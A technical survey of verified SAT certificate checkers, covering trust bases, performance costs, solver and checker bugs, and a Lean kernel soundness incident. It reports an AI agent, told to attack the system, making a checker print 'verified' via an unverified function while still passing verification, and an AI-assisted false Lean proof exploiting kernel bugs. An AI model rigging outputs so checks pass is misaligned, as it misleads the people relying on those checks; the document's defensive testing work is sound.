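Lean's core library also contains an LRAT checker, which Henrik Böving and colleagues verified for a command that proves facts about bit-vectors. Its theorem has the same form. The table compares these checkers with the faster of Philipp's two LRAT checkers, whose theorem starts from the bytes of the formula file. All of them also depend on the hardware, the operating system and the tool that checked the checker's correctness proof.

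| Checker | Proof tool | Level at which the proof stops | Steps accepted | Also trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2 checker | ACL2 | Lisp functions | RUP, RAT | formula reader, Lisp system |
| Coq checker | Coq | a function in Coq's language | RUP, RAT | formula reader, translation out of Coq, compiler |
| Lean core checker | Lean | a function in Lean's language | RUP, RAT | formula reader, Lean's compiler and runtime |
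| Philipp's fast checker | Verus | Rust source code | RUP, RAT | output code, Rust compiler |
| lrat_isa | Isabelle | LLVM code | RUP | C program around the checker, LLVM compiler |
| cake_lpr | HOL4 | x64 machine code | RUP, RAT, PR | parser's reading of unusual files |

### Mistakes just outside the proof

An error in the unverified code around a checker can make it report the wrong result, even if that code looks simple. Philipp made small deliberate changes to his verified programs and ran the verification again. One change swapped the calls that end the program after an acceptance and after a rejection. The altered checker printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, yet it still passed verification because the proof covered the checker's decision but not how the program reported it.

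Philipp then changed the program so that it can call the function that prints "verified" only where a proof shows that the formula is unsatisfiable. The body of that function remains unverified, and an AI agent he had told to attack the system exploited this. The agent made the printed line depend on a setting outside the program, and the altered checker still passed verification and the tests. A separate tool now rejects any change to the files that contain such functions.

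cake_lpr's theorem includes the printed line, which rules out this kind of error. A script that reads the line can still misread it. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) describes a script that looked for the word "VERIFIED" in a checker's output and so counted drat-trim's failure message, "s NOT VERIFIED", as a success. Scripts that look only at the exit code would fail with cake_lpr, because it returns 0, the usual code for success, even after a failed check.

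A checker labeled "verified" can also have gaps in its proof. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) examined a Lean-verified checker for model counting, the task of finding how many assignments satisfy a formula. Its correctness theorem depended on two unproved lemmas. Fichte and Szeider removed this dependency. Users can find such gaps by asking Lean to list the unproved assumptions behind a theorem.

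### From a verdict to a theorem

Even a perfect checker outputs only a line of text giving its verdict on a file. To use the result in a longer formal proof, a mathematician needs a named, precisely stated theorem inside the proof assistant. Bernardo Subercaseaux and colleagues needed such a theorem for a result about hexagons in sets of points. They ran cake_lpr and had a program write the checker's verdicts into Lean as axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Szeider objects that such an axiom contains whatever the program writes. No proof connects it to the formula that cake_lpr checked.

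It would be safer to have Lean's kernel replay every step of the certificate, but the resulting proof is as long as the certificate, and the existing tool for this ran out of memory at 63 megabytes. Szeider's tool lrat-catcher uses reflection instead. Lean already contains the checker as a function together with a proof that it is correct, so one successful run is enough:

```
for all texts f and c:  check(f, c) = true  =>  the formula in f is unsatisfiable

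(proved once)
check("p cnf 3 6 ...", "7 1 2 0 1 2 0 ...") = true

(result of running the checker)
the formula in "p cnf 3 6 ..." is unsatisfiable

(follows)
```

The kernel would be too slow to work out the middle line itself, so Lean compiles the checker, runs it as an ordinary program and records the result "true" as a new axiom. This is called native evaluation. The final theorem depends on this axiom and on Lean's three standard ones. Neither Lean's compiler nor its runtime is verified, and a bug in either could make the new axiom false. A theorem from lrat-catcher has a tighter link to the formula than a cake_lpr verdict, but relies on more unverified code to run the check.

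Large problems need one such axiom for every run, and Szeider's largest case study has more than 900,000. He argues that the number doesn't matter, because all of them rely on the same compiler and runtime.

### A theorem that covers hostile input

The largest certificates never exist as files. The solver sends its lines through a pipe, lrat-catcher checks them as they arrive, and nobody can look at them again afterwards. Szeider models the incoming data as a "feed", a function that returns the lines of block 0, block 1 and so on. His soundness theorem holds for every feed:

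for every feed: if the check of formula F on this feed returns "true", then F is unsatisfiable

The theorem covers any feed, so it still applies if an attacker takes over the solver or the connection scrambles the data. The attacker can either make the check fail or send a valid refutation. The trusted base grows only by the 171 lines of code that read from the pipe, and even these may deliver wrong data as long as they don't corrupt the checker's memory.

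The feed also needs a name inside Lean. Szeider declares it as a constant without a definition, because a definition could contradict what the pipe later delivers. An early version of lrat-catcher used the same constant for every run. He used it to check 174 terabytes of certificates for the hexagon problem. Each run worked correctly, but the axioms together implied that one fixed feed had refuted many different formulas. They contradicted one another, and Lean can prove anything from a contradiction, so Szeider does not claim the theorem. The current version creates a new constant for each run, but redoing the proof would mean solving the whole problem again.

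For stored certificates, lrat-catcher can divide the check into chunks. After each chunk it saves a snapshot of the current clauses, and the next chunk starts from that snapshot. A lemma for each chunk states that if the clauses at its end are unsatisfiable, so are those at its start. The last chunk derives the empty clause, so together the lemmas prove that the original formula is unsatisfiable. Another lemma combines separate theorems for the cases of a problem, if another certificate shows that the cases cover everything.

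The snapshots need no protection. Szeider tested this by damaging the snapshots and certificate pieces of one import in ten ways, for example by changing a digit or swapping two pieces, and by disturbing a stream in three more. Lean produced no theorem in any of these tests.

Once results are theorems, larger proofs can use them. Fichte and Szeider divided the Latin squares of order 8 (eight-by-eight grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column) into 737 cases and obtained a certified count for each. Lean then added the weighted counts and proved that there are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 such squares. If each case had only a separate verdict, someone would have to add the counts and show that the cases are complete outside the proof.

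### Who checks the checker's proof?

Verifying a checker seems only to shift trust from the checker to another program. The checker validates the solver's output, and a proof assistant validates the proof about the checker, but someone must then validate the proof assistant, and so on without end.

The usual reply is that each program in this chain can be smaller than the one before it. Within a proof assistant, only the small kernel has to be correct, a design principle called the de Bruijn criterion. According to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Lean's kernel has about 5,000 lines of C++, while its proof-finding components and mathematical library have millions. The same kernel checks thousands of unrelated proofs, so its bugs have many chances to show up.

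The proof about the checker can therefore be long and come from anyone. Philipp's AI agents wrote 1,408 lines of Isabelle for LRAT, and no human reviewed the proofs. A human does have to read the specification, which defines formulas and what it means to satisfy them. The LRAT specification is 26 lines of Isabelle. The faster checker uses a second version, 276 lines in Verus's language, and nobody has proved that the two versions match.

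Verus has no small kernel of this kind and relies on the SMT solver z3. Philipp's checkers in turn check the certificates for z3's answers about the checkers themselves. Checkers that Philipp's agents verified in Isabelle, without Verus, also accepted these certificates, so the argument is not circular.

The reply works less well for theorems that rely on native evaluation, because Lean's compiler and runtime must then be correct as well as the kernel. More proof cannot end the regress completely either, because a consistent logic as strong as these cannot prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem). Trust therefore has to rest partly on experience and on people reading the code.

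Using several checkers reduces this dependence. HOL4, Isabelle, ACL2, Coq and Lean have different kernels and mostly different authors, and a user can run the same certificate through checkers from all five. To cause a false result, kernel bugs would then have to make all five accept the same false certificate. Philipp compared his two LRAT checkers on 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 certificates that a correct checker must reject, and they agreed on every verdict. The tests also exposed six differences in how the checkers read formula files, and he then adopted a single grammar for both.

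Separate checkers can still share a mistake. Philipp's two checkers come from AI agents that nearly all run on the same model. He expects the different kernels to limit shared errors in the proofs, but sees no such limit for specifications and parsers. If both specifications contain the same wrong definition, both proofs will still succeed. Checkers that run on one computer also share its hardware and operating system, though a user can repeat the check on another machine. Every checker also receives the same formula, so if the formula misstates the original question, they will all correctly confirm an answer to the wrong question.

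## What certificates cost in time, memory and storage

An early verified checker, written in the theorem prover ACL2, took about a week to check a certificate that the unverified checker drat-trim could check in about 1.5 seconds. *Efficient, Verified Checking of Propositional Proofs* (Heule, Hunt and colleagues, 2017) presented a new ACL2 checker that checked the same certificate in less than 3 seconds.

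The old checker had to search for the clauses that force values. It also didn't support deletions, so its list of clauses only grew, and it kept its data in linked lists, which a program has to read from the start to find an entry. LRAT hints eliminated the search, but the data structures also affected speed. Heule and colleagues timed successive versions on a hard problem from the 2016 SAT Competition with a 5.6-gigabyte certificate. All the versions in the table use hints.

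| Change to the ACL2 checker | Checking time |
|---|---|
| clauses in a hash table | 5,342 s |
| deleted clauses cleared out of the table regularly | 2,355 s |
| values of variables in an array | 840 s |
| compressed certificate, read a few megabytes at a time | 260 s |

After these changes, converting the proof took longer than the verified check. Drat-trim needed about 20 minutes to turn the DRAT file for this problem into LRAT. The same pattern appeared in 89 certificates from the solver CryptoMiniSat. On the hard problems, conversion took about three times as long as solving, and the verified check took about a third as long as solving. Getting a verified answer therefore took more than four times as long as solving alone.

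### Writing the hints during the search

Drat-trim spends most of that time rediscovering which clauses the solver used. The designers of LRAT had expected that recording this in the solver would add a large overhead, but *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL* (Pollitt, Fleury and Biere, 2023) showed that it adds very little. When CaDiCaL traces a conflict back to its causes, it visits the clauses that forced each value, and those clauses in reverse order are the hints for the learned clause. If the solver then shortens the learned clause, it has to look up a few more clauses to justify each literal it drops.

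Simplification takes more bookkeeping. Suppose the formula contains ¬a ∨ b, ¬b ∨ c and ¬c ∨ a. Then a, b and c always have the same value, and CaDiCaL can replace b and c with a everywhere. A DRAT certificate needs only the rewritten clauses, but for LRAT, CaDiCaL also has to work out which of the three clauses justify the replacement in each rewritten clause, and list them as hints. Adding LRAT support to CaDiCaL took about two months. The hints took only two weeks of that, because by then CaDiCaL had a built-in LRAT checker to catch mistakes.

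Writing LRAT made CaDiCaL 5% slower on average than writing DRAT. Both versions discarded their output, so this figure excludes the time needed to write LRAT's larger files to disk. Pollitt and colleagues also compared complete workflows, each ending with a check by cake_lpr, on 127 unsatisfiable problems from the 2022 SAT Competition. On average, the DRAT workflow took 180% more time than solving alone, the workflow using the partly hinted format FRAT took 125% more, and the direct LRAT workflow took 30% more.

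For one family of problems, which CaDiCaL solved in under ten minutes each, the conversion of FRAT certificates never finished within the time limit. On a faster computer, one of these 400-megabyte certificates took nearly ten hours to convert.

### Trimming

Part of the 30% depends on discarding most of the certificate before the verified check. Like drat-trim, lrat-trim works backwards through the certificate, but it only has to follow the hint numbers and doesn't read the literals. It often cuts a certificate to between a half and a third of its original size. Pollitt and colleagues saw a few shrink to 1%, but in others 80% or more of the clauses were necessary.

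Pollitt, in *Efficient Certificate Checking*, gives the figures for one sudoku problem, again with cake_lpr as the verified checker:

| Certificate | Size | Size after trimming | Solving | Trimming | Verified check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 4,770 s | – | – | 4,770 s |
| DRAT | 21 GB | 13 GB | 4,801 s | 5,639 s | 812 s | 11,252 s |
| LRAT, untrimmed | 70 GB | – | 5,100 s | – | 3,819 s | 8,919 s |
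| LRAT, trimmed | 70 GB | 18 GB | 5,100 s | 263 s | 900 s | 6,263 s |

The hints make the LRAT file more than three times as large as the DRAT file. But they also make trimming quick, and four minutes of trimming saves almost 50 minutes of verified checking.

To trim a certificate, lrat-trim has to hold all of it in memory, which usually takes much more memory than the solver needed. It can also check forwards without trimming, which takes no more memory than the solver needed, but it then has to check every clause, useful or not. When many solvers wrote certificates to the same disk at once, some of the files ended up corrupt and lrat-trim reported errors.

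### Checking while the solver runs

With streaming, the checker reads each line through a pipe as the solver writes it, so nobody has to store the certificate. Heule and Scheucher did this with CaDiCaL and cake_lpr in *Happy Ending* (2024), a proof about hexagons in sets of points, and believed they were the first. They report that streaming added little overhead.

Lammich measured streaming on 151 problems from the 2022 competition, using CaDiCaL and two verified checkers:

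| | lrat_isa | cake_lpr |
|---|---|---|
| Problems certified | 151 | 138 |
| Checker's computing time, relative to the solver's | 6% | 61% |
| Checker's memory, relative to the solver's | 80% | 162 times |
| Extra waiting time, compared with solving alone | 10% | 43% |

Most of the 10% for lrat_isa comes from producing the certificate. Streaming it into the checker took only 2% longer than writing it to a file without checking it.

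The high memory figure for cake_lpr partly reflects how much memory it was given. Users have to set the amount in advance, and the program tends to use all of it. Lammich allotted 16 gigabytes to its main store, so it used about that much even on problems where the solver needed very little. Still, nobody knows the right setting before the solver has finished, and six of the 13 failures were due to lack of memory. Another six occurred because cake_lpr's strict parser rejected the input files, and one was a timeout.

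A proof can't be trimmed while it is being streamed, because nobody knows which clauses it needs until the search ends. This is probably why cake_lpr added 43% here but contributed to an overhead of only 30% in the tests with lrat-trim. There is little reason to trim with a checker as fast as lrat_isa.

A formally verified checker doesn't have to be slow. On stored certificates, the verified checker lrat_isa was slightly faster than lrat-trim, which has no correctness proof. Compared with lrat_isa, the unverified lrat-check needed 3.6 times as much computing time, cake_lpr 17 times, and the ACL2 checker 105 times. Lrat_isa had some advantage over these three because it reads a compact binary format.

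Philipp reports similar speed for the Rust checker that his AI agents wrote and verified. On 65 certificates of between 10 megabytes and 4.6 gigabytes, it was as fast as lrat-trim when using one thread and took 38% of lrat-trim's time when using eight. It was about 12 times faster than lrat-check and about 8 times faster than cake_lpr, which he ran only on the 29 certificates of up to 150 megabytes. He timed everything on one laptop that was also doing other work, and calls the timings indicative rather than controlled. That caution is justified, because his ratios imply that cake_lpr is faster than lrat-check, while in Lammich's tests cake_lpr was more than four times slower than lrat-check. The two researchers used different certificates and machines, so the ratios from either set of tests may not hold elsewhere.

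### The price of a Lean theorem

Producing a theorem in a proof assistant takes more computing resources than getting a verdict from a checker. Szeider ran the same certificates through several checkers and through lrat-catcher, his tool for importing them into Lean. Both certificates in the table concern Ramsey numbers, the smallest network sizes at which certain patterns become unavoidable.

| Tool | 276 MB: processor time | 276 MB: memory | 58.7 GB: processor time | 58.7 GB: memory |
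|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | 0.72 s | 0.03 GB | no figure | no figure |
| lrat-check | 2.77 s | 0.04 GB | 631 s | 0.62 GB |
| cake_lpr | 8.26 s | 8.93 GB | 2,560 s | 12.9 GB |
| lrat-catcher, streaming | 13.1 s | 1.58 GB | 3,110 s | 4.87 GB |
| lrat-catcher, whole file at once | 24.6 s | 4.41 GB | no figure | no figure |

lrat-catcher took 10.8 seconds to read the smaller certificate, 15 times as long as lrat_isa took with the same binary format, though lrat_isa is exceptionally fast. On the larger certificate, the Lean import used only about a fifth more processor time than cake_lpr, and less than half the memory. Streaming that certificate into Lean during solving increased the solving time by only 18%, from 294 minutes to 347, because the solver has to wait whenever the pipe is full.

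Very long certificates can waste memory in Lean's checker, because it keeps clauses in an array indexed by clause number and leaves an empty slot for each deleted clause. On a 491-gigabyte certificate, the array grew to hold a slot for every clause ever added, although at most 0.2% of them were in use at any one time. Szeider therefore added compaction, which periodically removes the empty slots and renumbers the remaining clauses. This cut peak memory from 23.0 to 3.67 gigabytes but increased processor time by 45%. He estimates that without compaction, a 27-terabyte certificate of the same kind would need more than the 811 gigabytes of memory in his machine.

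How often the checker compacts mainly affects its speed. On the 58.7-gigabyte certificate, 41 compactions more than halved memory use without measurably slowing the checker, while 2,668 compactions saved hardly any more memory and nearly quadrupled the processor time. Compaction helps little when a problem consists of many separate cases, because the checker starts afresh with each one.

In four of Szeider's five mathematical case studies, importing the certificates took 27% to 64% as much processor time as solving. In the fifth, on a structure called a Keller graph, importing took 199 hours and solving took 51. Almost all the extra time went into a long derivation that justifies the use of symmetry and contains RAT steps. The solvers produced roughly 6 to 17 gigabytes of certificate per processor-hour. They produced 25.9 terabytes in the largest study, none of which Szeider had to store.

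### Solvers that share clauses

All these measurements are for solvers that run on one processor, or on many processors that each handle a separate case. A distributed solver instead runs many copies on the same formula, and the copies share useful learned clauses. Michaelson, Schreiber and colleagues wrote in *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Distributed Clause-Sharing SAT Solvers* (2023) that such solvers could be up to 100 times faster than sequential ones but had no scalable way to produce certificates.

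When parallel copies of a solver share clauses, the log of a single copy is not a proof, because it uses clauses that other copies derived. A checker also needs the relevant parts of their logs. Heule et al. (2014) produced certificates for smaller parallel solvers and found that checking took about as long as the total processor time of all the copies. At that rate, an hour's work on 100 processors would need about 100 hours of checking. If the copies don't share clauses, the log of whichever one finishes first is enough, and checking takes about as long as the user waited for the answer.

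Michaelson and colleagues' method can produce a single proof from a large distributed run, but it relied on CaDiCaL's FRAT output. That output did not cover every technique, so they had to switch off most of the simplification the solver normally does during the search. Pollitt and colleagues give this limitation as one reason for making CaDiCaL write LRAT directly.

Schreiber (2024) argues in *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking* that the bottleneck is requiring a single file that a checker reads from start to finish at the end. In his design, checkers follow the reasoning of all the solver copies as it happens. A clause that passes a check is sent to other copies with a cryptographic signature, and their checkers accept it because of the signature, without seeing its derivation. On up to 2,432 processor cores, this reduced the median overhead to at most 42%, about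 a tenth of that of earlier methods.

This speed comes with a weaker guarantee than lrat_isa or cake_lpr offers, because the companion checkers Schreiber used had not been proved correct. The run also saves no record that someone else could check later. In *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, Götz, Dörr and Schreiber are trying to solve this second problem with a parallel proof format, so that users can keep a record without writing everything to one file.

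### Certificates for a series of questions

Many programs send a SAT solver a series of related queries. A hardware engineer, for example, may check whether a circuit can fail within one step, then within two, and so on. An incremental solver reuses clauses it learned from earlier queries, which saves a great deal of time.

Ordinary certificates don't fit this use, because a question may come with temporary assumptions. Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving*, use these clauses as an example:

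¬x1 ∨ x3 ∨ x4,  ¬x1 ∨ x3 ∨ ¬x4,  ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4,  ¬x2 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4

If x1 is true, the first two clauses require x3 to be true, and if x2 is true, the last two require x3 to be false. Under the assumptions x1 and x2, the answer is "unsatisfiable", but the clauses on their own are satisfiable. A correct certificate therefore can't end in the empty clause. In the new format, called LIDRUP, the certificate derives ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 for this question and then continues with the next one.

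The format also separates clauses the solver has permanently deleted from clauses it has only set aside. A simplification that was safe for one question may stop being safe when the user adds new clauses, and the solver then has to restore the clauses it set aside. The checker can compare the certificate with a separate record of the questions to make sure the solver answered the ones it was asked.

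Fazekas and colleagues tested this on 300 circuit models, with up to 1,000 steps each. Checking slowed CaDiCaL noticeably, but it was still faster than three other incremental solvers running without checks, and much faster than CaDiCaL starting from scratch for every question. They also tested it inside the SMT solver cvc5 on 1,754 problems in linear real arithmetic, with five minutes for each. Cvc5 solved 1,671 without certificates and 1,650 with streaming and checking. This small loss reflects only the SAT part of the work, because the checker assumes the theory lemmas are correct. Certificates for the lemmas add more overhead.

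### The costs that still deter users

Checking a single run of CaDiCaL makes the user wait about 10% longer, stores nothing, and needs less than twice the memory, so overhead is no longer a good reason to skip the check. But this holds only for solvers that write hints. In November 2026, Philipp was still using drat-trim to convert Kissat's DRAT certificates, so anyone who wants Kissat's speed still has to run a search for hints. Adding hints to an existing solver can also be a lot of work. Fazekas and colleagues added the hint-free version of their format to CryptoMiniSat because changing the whole solver to record hints "looked daunting".

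Storage is the other problem that engineering hasn't removed. Streaming avoids it by discarding the certificate, so anyone who later doubts the result has to solve the problem again. This hardly matters for a formula that takes an hour to solve, but few people will be able to repeat a computation that took thousands of processor-hours. Keeping the certificate for such a computation means storing terabytes of data that hardly anyone will read.

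## Wrong answers found in solvers and checkers

Certificates are worth producing and checking only if solvers do give wrong answers. Most of the evidence that they do comes from fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for failures. In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010) fuzzed SAT solvers and solvers for quantified Boolean formulas, which can also state that something holds for all or for some values of a variable. They found crashes, "satisfying" assignments that did not satisfy the formula, and wrong answers about satisfiability. They also automated delta debugging, which repeatedly deletes part of a failing formula and keeps each deletion if the solver still fails, so that developers have a much smaller formula to study.

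### How a fuzzer recognises a wrong answer

Fuzzers can easily detect crashes, but wrong answers are harder to detect because the correct answer for a generated formula is usually unknown. The simplest remedy is to give the formula to two solvers. If they disagree, the fuzzer takes the assignment from the solver that answered "satisfiable" and substitutes it into the formula. If the formula evaluates to true, the solver that answered "unsatisfiable" is wrong. Otherwise, the assignment is wrong, though the formula may still be satisfiable. This method misses any error that both solvers make.

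SAT competitions could also miss wrong answers. Without certificates, organisers can refute an "unsatisfiable" answer only with a satisfying assignment, either from another entrant or from the way the problem was built. A wrong answer to a problem that nobody else solves would count as a success. In 2013, the competition began to require certificates in the tracks for unsatisfiable problems, which prevented this in those tracks.

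Fuzzers can also build formulas whose answer they know in advance. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, did this by merging two formulas with the same known answer. Take x > 0 ∧ x > 1 and y < 0 ∧ y < 1, which are both satisfiable. The fuzzer introduces a variable z to stand for x + y, so that x equals z − y and y equals z − x, and makes some of these replacements:

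(x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1) ∧ (z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1)

Any solutions of the two original formulas, such as x = 2 and y = −1, also solve the merged one when z = x + y, which is 1 here. A solver that answers "unsatisfiable" is therefore wrong, and the fuzzer can detect the error without a second solver. CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, gave this wrong answer on a merged formula that used multiplication and integer division. Its developers traced the error to a recent code change.

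Merging unsatisfiable formulas takes more care, because z might not equal x + y. For example, x > 0 ∧ x < 0 and y ≠ y are both unsatisfiable, but the merged formula x > 0 ∧ z − y < 0 ∧ z − x ≠ y is true for x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. The fuzzer therefore adds the condition z = x + y. It also joins the two formulas with "or", which probably makes them harder to refute.

The same three researchers had even more success with a cruder method. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, took existing formulas, swapped operators for others of the same type, such as ">" for "=", and compared the answers of z3 and CVC4. The program has only 212 lines. In one case it started from 2a/a > a · a > 1 and after two swaps reached

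2a/a = a/a = 1

If a is not zero, 2a/a is 2 and the formula is false. If a is zero, both fractions are 0/0. The SMT standard allows division by zero to have any value, so 0/0 can be 1 and the formula is satisfiable, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable".

### What the campaigns found

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input*, later varied the solver's options as well as the formula. Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Once4All*, used the language model GPT-4 to read the solvers' documentation and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. Earlier researchers had asked language models to write test formulas directly, and about half of the results were invalid. The Once4All fuzzer inserted the generated pieces into formulas that had triggered bugs in the past. GPT-4 had to write the programs only once, and the fuzzer then used them to produce about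 ten million tests.

| Campaign | Solvers | Testing time | Confirmed bugs | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic fusion | z3, CVC4 | 4 months | 45 | 29 |
| Operator mutation | z3, CVC4 | 12 months | 819 | 184 |
| Yao and colleagues | z3, CVC4 | 6 months | 518 | no figure |
| Sun and colleagues | z3, cvc5 | no figure | 43 | 4 |

The operator-mutation campaign found 157 soundness bugs in z3 in a year. Between April 2015 and October 2019, before any of this fuzzing, people had reported fewer than 150, almost all of them users whose own programs had gone wrong. Of the 184 soundness bugs across the two solvers, 125 affected the default settings. Over five years, this group's campaigns found 1,825 bugs in z3 and in CVC4 or cvc5, including 483 soundness bugs.

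These totals overstate the number of errors that certificates could prevent. The published counts of "soundness bugs" combine wrong "unsatisfiable" answers with wrong "satisfiable" answers, which a user can often detect by testing the assignment. Most of the other bugs are crashes, which produce no answer. The counts are also weak evidence of how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer, because fuzzers deliberately produce odd formulas.

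The small number in the last row may reflect improvements in the solvers, since tests by the operator-mutation group found that newer versions were correct more often. Sun and colleagues also found three bugs in z3 that had survived for more than six years. Most of the other bugs they found were present only in development versions, so developers keep introducing new bugs as they remove old ones. Even the best fuzzers in their comparison ran less than half of the solvers' lines of code in 24 hours, so many bugs could remain undiscovered.

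### Wrong answers from solvers in November 2026

Philipp compared several solvers with cvc5, with exhaustive search and with his verified checkers. In its default configuration, z3 made a simple mistake about finite sets. The query asked for a set B of integers such that

B ⊆ {0, 1, 2, 3},  0 ∈ B,  |B ∪ B| = 4

B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, since the union of a set with itself is the same set. Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" in every version Philipp tried, including one with recent fixes for finite sets. It also made the opposite error, returning "satisfiable" for a query in which A ∪ C is empty but A is not.

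Z3 also gave a wrong answer on integer division when run with a non-default option. The query was to find an integer x between −4 and 4 such that dividing x by 5, and then the result by 2, doesn't give 0. Z3 answered "unsatisfiable", but x = −1 is a solution. In the SMT standard, the remainder can't be negative, so −1 divided by 5 is −1, with remainder 4, and −1 divided by 2 is −1 again, with remainder 1. Philipp's verified checkers did not certify z3's wrong refutations of this kind.

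Clasp is an answer-set solver, which takes a user's rules and finds the sets of facts they support, called answer sets. A bug made it report that a two-rule program had no answer sets when the program had two. The same bug made it report a solution as optimal when there was a better one, which clasp found under a different setting. The cause was a simplification that removed a fact from one side of a rule when it also appeared on the other. Users who write programs in the normal input language don't encounter the bug, because the tool that prepares the input for clasp avoids such rules.

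Boolector and Bitwuzla, two bit-vector solvers, parsed some "let" expressions incorrectly. SMT queries can use "let" to introduce temporary names, and under the standard, definitions in the same "let" can't refer to one another. One of Philipp's queries has a variable a, defines a new a as 5 and b as a in a single "let", and requires b to be 0. The query is satisfiable because b is the original a, which can be 0. Boolector used the new a, so b was 5, and it returned "unsatisfiable". Bitwuzla 0.9.1 made the same mistake in a slightly more complicated case.

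If a solver misreads a query as "5 = 0", it can still correctly prove that formula unsatisfiable. A certificate that starts after the solver has read the query can't expose this kind of error, so the checker has to read the query itself.

Philipp reported the z3 and clasp bugs to their maintainers on 18 November. By 21 November the clasp maintainers had fixed both clasp bugs, and the z3 maintainers had closed all three z3 reports, two with a fix. He didn't report the "let" bug, because Bitwuzla 0.10.0 already fixes it and nobody maintains Boolector any more.

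### Checkers that accept proofs of satisfiable formulas

Philipp found similar defects in three unverified proof checkers. The simplest is in lrat-check, which comes with drat-trim. The formula has the clauses x1 ∨ x2 and ¬x1 ∨ x2, so making x2 true satisfies it. The certificate is a single line:

```
3 0 0
```

This adds the empty clause as clause 3 and gives no hints. A checker should find no conflict and reject the line, but lrat-check accepted it. Philipp's tests produced 229 certificates with this kind of fault, in which the hints for the empty clause don't lead to a conflict. The bug had returned after an earlier fix, and someone had already reported it and proposed a new fix.

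Version 0.2.0 of lrat-trim mishandled tautologies, clauses that are always true. In one example, the formula consists of clause 1, x1 ∨ ¬x1, and clause 2, ¬x1, so it is satisfiable with x1 false. The certificate adds the empty clause with hints 1 and 2. Neither literal of clause 1 has a value when the check begins, so the clause forces no assignment and the checker should reject the hint. Lrat-trim accepted the certificate, as if clause 1 had forced x1 to be true and made clause 2 false.

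The bug in drat-trim concerns how it reads numbers. The formula file is:

```
p cnf 10 2
8 0
-010 0
```

The formula's header declares ten variables and two clauses. The clauses are x8 and ¬x10, so the formula is satisfiable with x8 true and x10 false. The certificate contains only "0", the empty clause.

In the programming language C, and in many others, a leading zero can mean that a number is in base 8. In base 8, "10" stands for one eight and no ones, so "010" is 8. Drat-trim follows this convention and reads "-010" as −8:

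| | Intended reading | Drat-trim's reading |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | x8 | x8 |
| Second clause | ¬x10 | ¬x8 |
| Unit propagation | x8 true, x10 false, no conflict | x8 both true and false, a conflict |
| Empty clause | rejected | accepted |

Drat-trim therefore reports that it has verified the proof. Philipp's checkers read the number as −10 and reject the certificate.

These bugs are unlikely to affect an honest user, because programs that write formulas rarely put zeros in front of numbers, and a faulty checker does harm only if the solver's answer is also wrong. But the solver and checker could share a bug. If a solver also read "-010" as −8, it would answer "unsatisfiable", and drat-trim would confirm it. Someone who wanted to deceive a user could also write the one-line certificates by hand. In the workflow where drat-trim only adds hints, the verified checker reads the formula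 file again, so a drat-trim error can't cause a false acceptance.

The maintainer of lrat-trim confirmed the bug in the latest release and said that the development version already rejected the bad proof. By 21 November, Philipp had received no reply about drat-trim.

### A valid proof of the wrong problem

The fault in Sundance, the small SMT solver for program verification, got past a verified checker. An SMT script can ask several questions in a row. The command "push" opens a temporary section, and "pop" removes everything that the section added. Philipp's example does the following:

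```
declare an integer x
push
assert x = 1
pop
assert x = 2
is this satisfiable?
```

When the solver is asked to check satisfiability, only x = 2 is left, so the correct answer is "satisfiable". Sundance ignored "push" and "pop", combined both assertions and answered "unsatisfiable". Its proof correctly shows that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker was right to accept the proof, because its theorem is about the clauses given to the checker, and those came from Sundance.

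Shah and colleagues had checked the proof of every "unsatisfiable" answer in their evaluation of Sundance, and only one check did not finish. Such checks could not have exposed this error, because they also start from clauses that Sundance wrote. Philipp's SMT checkers avoid the problem by reading the script themselves, including its "push" and "pop" commands, and rejecting any proof that relies on an assertion no longer in force. The Sundance maintainers plan to fix the bug.

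Philipp's own system had a similar fault during development. One program checked that a query correctly expressed what the verifier meant, and another checked the query's proof. A reviewing agent found a specially written name that the two programs split differently, which led the system to approve a false claim even though its tests had passed. Philipp made both programs follow the same rules, then compared how they read two million generated inputs and found no other differences.

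### A false proof in Lean

In July 2026, Lean accepted a false theorem. People use Lean to verify checkers and to turn certificates into theorems, so the fault was one level deeper than a bug in a checker. Lean's chief developer, Leonardo de Moura, wrote an account of the incident, and skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes long parts of it.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof had no declared gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

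The bug was in how the kernel handled definitions of new types. In Lean, a type can have parameters. For example, the type of lists has the type of its elements as a parameter. When a definition uses such a type, the kernel constructs and checks an auxiliary definition. If none of the rules for building elements of the inner type mentions a parameter, that parameter disappears from the auxiliary definition, so the kernel never checked it. Kumar's file had a meaningless expression in place of such a parameter. Lean's normal input system would have caught it, but a program can send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this an error in the implementation and says that Lean's logic is unaffected.

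The proof also got past a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written Lean checker. Nanoda examined the missing parameter, but an unrelated bug made it accept that expression, so the file exploited two different bugs at once. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Another checker, lean4lean, has the same bug as the kernel because its developers copied this part of the kernel's design.

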